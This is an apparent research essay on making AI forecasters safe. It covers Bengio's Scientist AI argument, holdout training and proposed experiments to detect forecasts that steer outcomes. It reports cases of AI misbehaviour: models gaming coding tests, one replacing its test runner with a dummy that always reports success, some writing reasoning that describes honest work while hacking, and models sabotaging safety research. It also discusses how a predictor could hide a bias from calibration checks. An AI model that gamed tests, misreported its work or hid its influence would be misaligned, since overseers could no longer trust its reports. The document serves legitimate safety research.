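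One objection is that a trained predictor might contain an inner optimizer, which searches for outputs that serve its own objective. Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the dangerous errors doesn't matter. Whether the errors come from an inner optimizer or from ordinary inaccuracy, sustaining the harm takes the same coordinated pattern, which they expect to be rare within any band. The inequality does hold whatever the cause, but the estimate of R_shell depends heavily on the cause, because one goal can produce thousands of coordinated errors. They also note that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes plans that depend on remembering earlier answers harder to carry out. But a predictor could still give a false answer whenever the question itself shows that doing so would serve its objective.

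A predictor might also contain information about a danger without reporting it. To make this harder, a component called the Explainer proposes plain-language statements relevant to a question. The predictor assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system combines them into a forecast. A false assurance of safety then needs supporting statements with mutually consistent probabilities, and training penalizes inconsistency. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, since a network may contain information that it never expresses in words. An inner optimizer could, in principle, give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They rely on the bound to argue that this is improbable, so this reply can be no stronger than the estimates of R_shell and C_bad.

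Bengio claimed less in his talk. He accepted that a predictor might withhold what it knows, but argued that with enough data and computation people could trust its confident statements and treat its uncertainty as a reason for caution. He could not completely rule out that the predictor's statements would drift from their ordinary meanings. According to the written argument, the share of questions on which the predictor is wrongly confident should shrink towards zero as training continues, but a few such questions may remain. Any one of them would be enough for a predictor that is waiting for an opportunity.

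Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a simpler result in an appendix, which requires no estimate of how training affects dangerous predictors. It shows that as the predictor approaches the posterior, the deployed system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. But no real training run reaches this limit, and the result helps only if the posterior is safe.

The posterior might be unsafe if it gives weight to the hypothesis that a hostile agent controls the data, as in anthropic capture. Bengio and colleagues reply that questions about the predictor's explanations would reveal such a hypothesis if it were dominant, and that believing in a hostile agent would raise the estimated harm and make the guardrail stricter. This reply works if the hypothesis predicts harm. A simulator who wanted to manipulate people could keep harm out of the simulated record, which would lower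 the estimate. The theorem would not reveal this problem, because it measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities.

### Limits of the argument and outside criticism

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile prompts, and rigged priors or datasets. They also exclude agents built around the predictor and consider only one predictor at a time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover two predictors whose forecasts together sustain a bank panic, which can happen with two counterfactual oracles.

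In a later article for a wider audience in *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) state without these qualifications that the design "removes incentives" for the predictor to manipulate people. This is a fair description of the training objective, but a predictor that had learned a goal would have its own incentives, and the argument is only that such a predictor is improbable. Lu and Bengio also rely on several other layers of protection, including independent verification, limits on what an agent can access, and monitoring that the agent cannot influence.

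An informal post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, criticizes the general proposal rather than the bound. Its author points out that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it. The predictor would then have influence without seeking it, and safety would depend on the guardrail or on the people reading the answer. The author also argues that nobody can find the correct causal model without either acting on the world or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly.

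Other doubts are practical. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, mentions critics who think the approach would be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter. Bengio told him that training for honesty requires changing only the objective and the way developers process the data. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way and that LawZero was testing each component at increasing scale. The July announcement proposes experiments to check the theorem's assumptions, so the argument for small values of C_bad and R_shell is still theoretical.

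### Fixed datasets compared with withheld forecasts

Under holdout training, a published forecast can still change the questions the predictor trains on later, so a farsighted predictor could use its forecasts to make those questions easier. A Scientist AI predictor cannot do this within a run, because the run's dataset is fixed and nothing the predictor publishes can change it.

Bengio and colleagues allow the outcomes of published forecasts to enter the dataset of a later training run as ordinary observations. Suppose this year's predictor publishes a 0.98 probability that a bank will fail, and the forecast causes a bank run that makes it fail. Next year's dataset records the failure, but no update rewards this year's predictor for it. If the new predictor starts from fresh random parameters, it doesn't inherit any tendency to steer outcomes. However, it may treat the failure as evidence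 that banks of this kind are weak, unless the dataset also records the published forecast, which would let it learn that the forecast caused the bank run.

Carelessly comparing the two predictors could also bring back the reward for steering. Suppose the developer tests both on last year's banks, without giving either the forecasts the newspaper published, and keeps the one with the lower penalty. The old predictor forecasts 0.98 and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.0196. A new one that forecasts 0.10, the chance of failure if no one reads a forecast, has a penalty of 0.794, so the developer keeps the predictor that caused the failures. Bengio and colleagues forbid selecting future predictors by the results of deployment, but here those results enter the test as ordinary data. Including the published figure in each question would remove the old predictor's advantage, since an accurate new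 predictor would also answer 0.98. Scoring both only on withheld forecasts would remove it too, provided the same draw withheld every forecast about a given bank.

Holdout training has the advantage of checking forecasts against live events, so its labels change as the world does. Scientist AI depends more on a good prior and informative data, but it is designed to predict what would happen if someone published any given forecast. Holdout training teaches a predictor only what happens when nobody reads its forecast.

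The two methods could be combined. A developer who chooses at random which forecasts to withhold is running an experiment on the effects of publication. If banks with a published forecast of 0.98 fail 98 percent of the time, and similar banks with the same forecast withheld fail 10 percent of the time, the difference measures the effect. The developer could add records of both groups to the dataset for a later Scientist AI run. The predictor could then learn how forecasts affect banks without acting on the world itself, which would partly answer the objection that observation alone cannot reveal causes. Bengio and colleagues suggest a smaller version, in which developers create toy situations where forecasts change outcomes and include the results in the training data.

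## Experiments on tendencies that survive the removal of their reward

Most arguments about what a predictor learns when nothing rewards influence are theoretical. Language models that make forecasts would be the obvious way to test them, but nobody appears to have published a direct test in 2025 or 2026. Researchers could tell a model that publishing its forecast will change the outcome, check whether the forecast shifts, and then check whether training on the outcomes of forecasts that nobody read changes this.

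Existing tests of language-model forecasters mostly measure how they respond to information. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), for example, studies how models revise their answers to yes/no questions after receiving news, and mentions only in its ethical statement that forecasts may influence decisions in politics, economics or health. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) examines whether a fake news article can change a forecast. Once models had been shown the article, it reversed 82 percent of the stock forecasts and 74 percent of the prediction-market forecasts that had disagreed with it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes research on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change outcomes, as a search for algorithms whose models do well in the conditions they create. A predictor that steered the world towards easy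 outcomes could do very well by that standard.

The closest experiment on predictors is a small one in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), which develops Hudson's proposal to score predictors against each other. It used models in a toy environment that had already learned to manipulate a decision-maker. Removing the incentive to manipulate reduced the manipulation more slowly and less completely than training the models in a zero-sum contest for accuracy, so some of the tendency outlasted its reward. Holdout training from the start is an easier case because it never rewards manipulation, but a developer who switches to it after a period of online scoring would face the problem Hudson studied.

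The other relevant experiments involve models that write code or lists of numbers. In each, some models acquired an undesirable tendency that the training examples did not show or reward.

### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

In the classic example of a wrong goal surviving correct rewards, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021), an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. In its training levels, running right had always led to the coin. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last 20 percent of the level, the agent learned to go to the coin wherever it was.

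In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) produced a bad tendency without any such gap between training and testing. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with test cases, one of which was incorrect. A program could pass every test only by making an exception for the incorrect case, which they counted as a hack. The model hacked 28 percent of the time when the prompt encouraged it to pass the tests by any means.

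They then built a training set of only honest solutions. They sampled ten attempts at each problem, filtered out hacks with a language model judge, and read many of the solutions by hand, which caught two or three hacks the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They trained one copy of the model on these examples with the original prompt, which encouraged hacking, and it hacked less than before. They trained another copy on the same examples without that encouragement, and it hacked significantly more than the original model on new problems of the same kind.

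The reasoning before each answer is the likely explanation. In one example, the model had to find the smallest of three integers, and the tests wrongly gave the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 as 20. The model noted that it could write a workaround for the incorrect test, then wrote a correct program. The model mentioned test cases in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32 percent, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20 percent. With the original prompt removed, the model was learning to think about the tests in this way without being asked.

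When Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the same correct answers, hacking rose in GPT-4o, which had only a weak tendency to hack, but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before the training. In every case, the model hacked more than it did after training with the original prompt. Nobody in the discussion had yet tried training on the programs alone, without the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

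The same effect could occur in a language model that reasons in writing before it forecasts. The model might consider how depositors will react to various figures, then ignore those reactions and report an accurate 0.10. If the forecast is withheld and scores well, training may reinforce the whole passage, including the thoughts about depositors. Thinking about readers' reactions is a step toward exploiting them, though it is not the same thing.

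However, the harmful result appeared only when the prompt changed between writing the solutions and training on them. Ordinary holdout training updates the predictor in the same context in which it made the forecast, which is closer to the version of the experiment where hacking fell. A developer could lose this protection by asking a model to weigh the effects of publication, keeping its most accurate withheld forecasts, and training on them without that instruction. Azarbal has also worked on the reverse technique, which generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and trains on them under more permissive prompts.

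### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even after every visible trace of the trait has been filtered out, which they called subliminal learning. In their experiments, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of owls, writes unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. A "student" that starts from the same base model trains on the filtered material and often acquires the trait. The researchers compare it with a second student trained on numbers from an ordinary model.

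*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect and found that it varied widely across models and traits. When the teacher favoured Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a control student. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in a Ministral model. Some traits shifted in the opposite direction, with Qwen becoming less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them. A classifier trained to separate a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5, so inspecting the data would have given little warning.

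Van der Weijden and colleagues found that the effect grew as they went from three-digit numbers to single digits, although they had expected shorter numbers to carry less of the trait. A percentage forecast could therefore carry a trait from one model to another despite being short. Ordinary language can also transmit traits, although results there are mixed too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases instead of numbers and found strong transmission for two of five animal preferences, weak effects for two and no significant effect for one.

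Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA leaves a network's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on context. Qwen named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and up to 50.4 percent afterwards, but in only about 13 percent when they tested it without the standard system prompt. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

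A trait that disappears from a model's answers may still be present inside it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed an owl preference down ten generations of Qwen, each trained only on numbers generated by the one before. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100 percent in the teachers to 55.6 percent after one generation and 21.1 percent after ten. These rates may not be typical, since two of the three chains began with teachers chosen for the unusually large share of their output that passed the filter. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the last generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still pointed in the teachers' direction on every question.

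Holdout training largely avoids this problem in its labels, because the record of whether a bank failed comes from the world, not another model. The risk arises earlier if a developer first trains the predictor on forecasts or explanations written by an older model. If that model learned to steer under online scoring and shares the new one's base, keeping only its accurate forecasts might not remove the tendency, just as filtering the numbers did not remove the preference for owls. Nobody appears to have tested whether a tendency to influence readers can spread this way, and the traits in these experiments were much simpler.

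### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

The strongest evidence for removing a bad reward comes from work on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied models that learned to hack Anthropic's coding environments. The models went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, though training had rewarded only the hacks. Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

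In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained in a repaired version of the environment, where hacks earned no reward, stayed less misaligned. That comparison supports withholding, which also stops training from rewarding exploits. It does not show whether repairing the environment later would reverse the misalignment.

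In some runs, Jose and Stastny still rewarded hacks but said in the prompt that hacking was acceptable for the task, a method called inoculation prompting. These models still hacked, but they scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never hacked. The effect of rewarding a behavior can apparently depend on how the model interprets that behavior.

Changing the model's stated beliefs beforehand was less successful. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even in debate and under hostile prompts. But after it learned to hack, its average misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. This is a reason for caution about a forecaster trained on documents that describe it as indifferent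 to outcomes, since it might repeat the claim sincerely in every interview and still generalize badly from later training.

Other replications were weaker. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom worked at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. Their models learned to hack consistently, but the overall rate of misalignment was only between about 2 and 15 percent in the runs they listed. Most of the misalignment appeared in a few tests, and one model became less misaligned. Jose and Stastny report that the three researchers also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. When training included a penalty for moving too far from the original model, some models hacked while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem, which matters for forecasters that explain themselves.

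In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to hack rewards led to almost no wider misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of coding tasks without first teaching them about hacks. Both models came to hack frequently, and GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success. But their scores on six tests of wider misalignment stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi was already failing before training. Telling GPT-OSS during training that hacking was evil, in the hope of making its disobedience generalize, made no difference. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and only a slight general drive to use them.

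These results weaken the case that a model will develop a broad influence-seeking goal when nothing has rewarded steering. If direct rewards for cheating sometimes produce only local habits, an unrewarded goal should be harder to acquire. The models in the MONA experiments also did not learn multi-step cheating when training stopped crediting it. However, these experiments all used reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps or obvious loopholes. A forecaster that produces one number at a time might be safer, or its influence might be harder to notice.

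### A direct test of forecasters

A decisive experiment would train three copies of one base model: one on published forecasts that simulated readers had acted on, one on forecasts of events that had already ended, and one on a random share of its forecasts that were withheld from readers. The readers must be simulated because publishing forecasts to real people could cause harm, such as bank runs. Researchers should give the copies the same number of scored forecasts on similar subjects. They should also choose checkpoints in the same way for each copy, because Krueger and colleagues found that selection alone can favour steering.

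The copy trained on published forecasts shows whether the test can detect steering. It needs reinforcement learning that credits it for the whole outcome, including its forecast's effect on that outcome, because an ordinary gradient step treats the label as fixed. If this copy doesn't steer, finding that the withheld copy doesn't either will be little evidence that withholding works. A fourth copy could train on published forecasts first and withheld ones afterwards, to test whether withholding removes an existing tendency to steer.

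The data for the historical copy must be chosen carefully. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that human forecasts may leak into a model's training data or search results, so that the model can copy a market's probability instead of working out its own. People read those forecasts, and some of the forecasts may have affected the events they predicted. Using invented companies and elections for the scored questions in all three arms would avoid this.

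Heitzig points out that a scored predictor could, at least in principle, pick whichever self-fulfilling answer suits it, so the test questions should have more than one answer that is accurate once published. Suppose an event has a 55 percent chance of happening if nobody reads the forecast. If the published forecast is 0.60 or more, readers' reactions raise the chance to 80 percent, and if it is lower, they reduce the chance to 30 percent. Forecasts of 0.30 and 0.80 are both accurate once published and equally far from 0.55, but 0.80 has a lower expected Brier penalty, 0.16 instead of 0.21. A mirrored question swaps "yes" and "no", so that the low forecast has the lower penalty.

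| What the trained copy does | Published forecast, original question | Published forecast, mirrored question |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the unread outcome | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Predicts the public outcome, with no preference | 0.30 or 0.80 | 0.20 or 0.70 |
| Steers towards predictability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Steers towards "yes" | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Researchers should also vary the threshold at which readers react. Otherwise, a copy that starts from the event's probability if nobody reads the forecast, then works through readers' reactions step by step, will always reach the same accurate answer, which could be mistaken for a preference. Some questions should also be ones where publishing a forecast makes it less likely to come true. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) gives the example of elections, where a candidate's supporters may stay home or the other side may rally if victory looks certain. Such questions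 would distinguish a copy that understands its readers from one that has only learned that confident forecasts come true.

Each question would appear in several versions, with the copy told that people will certainly read the answer, that nobody will, or that people will read it but cannot affect the event. The last version controls for the wording, because a sentence about publication could shift forecasts for reasons unrelated to steering. Wording affected conclusions in *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), where AI agents analysed identical data to decide whether stock returns were predictable. One agent, Opus, concluded that they were in 32 percent of cases when a sentence in its instructions said that success was very unlikely, and in 61 percent when the sentence said that earlier research had found a real signal.

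Researchers would also need to repeat each question, because forecasts vary by chance. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, running the forecaster again without a fake article reversed 17 percent of the stock forecasts that had opposed the article's direction. If a copy without a preference chooses the more predictable answer half the time, about 400 independent questions would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a copy that chooses it 57 percent of the time.

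Asking each trained model more questions cannot make up for too few training runs, because runs that differ only in their random seed can behave differently. Golechha and colleagues trained the same Olmo model twice with different seeds and tested whether it would frame a human colleague to get an AI trading program expanded. One version did so 65 percent of the time and the other 39 percent. With five runs for each of two training methods, there are 252 ways to divide the ten results into two groups of five. The chance that every run of the method predicted to steer more would, by luck, steer more than every run of the other is therefore 1 in 252.

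The copy trained on published forecasts could also help researchers look for a hidden tendency. Following the approach of Vo and colleagues, they could measure how its internal activity differs from the base model's and check whether the withheld copy's activity has shifted in the same direction. This check would matter if the withheld copy behaved well because it recognized the simulated bank as a test. A match would need careful interpretation because the two copies will also have learned many of the same forecasting skills.

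If the withheld copy forecasts 0.55 and 0.45 even when it is certain that people will read its forecasts, it has learned, at least in this setting, to predict what would happen if nobody read them. If it reliably forecasts 0.80 and 0.20, it has come to favour predictable outcomes without any reward for producing them. If it chooses between the accurate forecasts in no consistent pattern, it has learned to account for its influence but not to seek it.

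### What withheld forecasts can reveal in use

A developer who uses holdout training can learn something from her own records, although less than from the controlled experiment. She cannot infer intent by comparing the withheld forecasts with the published ones, because the random draw happens after the predictor answers, so any distortion appears equally in both groups, apart from chance. A systematic difference would suggest that the draw was faulty or that operators published some forecasts selectively.

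Comparing the outcomes is more useful because it measures influence. A large effect, such as a panic at most banks, shows up quickly, but smaller ones take longer to detect. Suppose publication raises the failure rate from 10 to 12 percent, and the developer withholds one forecast in 20. She would need about 1,870 withheld forecasts, and 19 times as many published ones, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. The comparison would measure the effect of publication but wouldn't show whether the predictor sought it.

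To look for distortion, she can check whether the withheld forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 12 percent chance happen about 12 percent of the time. If the true rate is q and the forecasts are off by d, the number of withheld forecasts she needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q(1 − q) / d²

where 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detection. For a true rate of 0.1 and a bias of 0.02, this is 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004 = 1,764.

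| Bias around a true rate of 0.1 | Withheld forecasts needed | Total forecasts if one in 20 is withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 280 | about 5,600 |
| 0.02 | about 1,764 | about 35,300 |
| 0.01 | about 7,060 | about 141,000 |

Comparing Brier scores would take four times as many forecasts as testing calibration. The developer would need about 7,060 withheld forecasts for the same 80 percent chance of showing that an honest predictor scores better than one with a bias of 0.02. The earlier figure of 3,600 was for an average difference of two standard errors, which gives only about an even chance of detection. A calibration test compares the biased forecast of 0.12 with the true rate of 0.10. The Brier comparison depends on whether the observed rate is above or below 0.11, the midpoint between the two forecasts. That midpoint is only half as far from the true rate, and halving the distance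 quadruples the number of forecasts needed.

These numbers are for a sample in which every forecast has the same bias. If the predictor raises some forecasts and lowers others, the errors may cancel out in the average. If it distorts only its forecasts on one type of question, and that type makes up 1 percent of the total, the developer needs 1,764 withheld forecasts of that type, or about 3.5 million forecasts overall. She also has to know which type to examine. Searching through hundreds of categories would turn up some apparent biases by chance, so she would need new data to confirm them.

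Miscalibration alone is not enough to identify its cause. The predictor may have outdated information about banks, it may round badly, or some of the withheld forecasts may have leaked. It would be more suspicious if the forecasts were accurate where publication has little effect and slightly too high where a small increase in the forecast would start a run. Even this pattern could arise without influence-seeking, since banks with nervous depositors may be harder to judge.

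The developer could give the predictor invented cases about a bank that differ only in the threshold, meaning the published figure that would start a run. She would set the threshold at random and tell the predictor so, so that it could not treat nervous depositors as evidence of a weak bank. A predictor of what would happen if its forecast went unread has no reason to change its answer. If the forecasts of the developer's predictor rose from 0.12 to 0.15 when the threshold rose, ignorance about banks would no longer be a good explanation.
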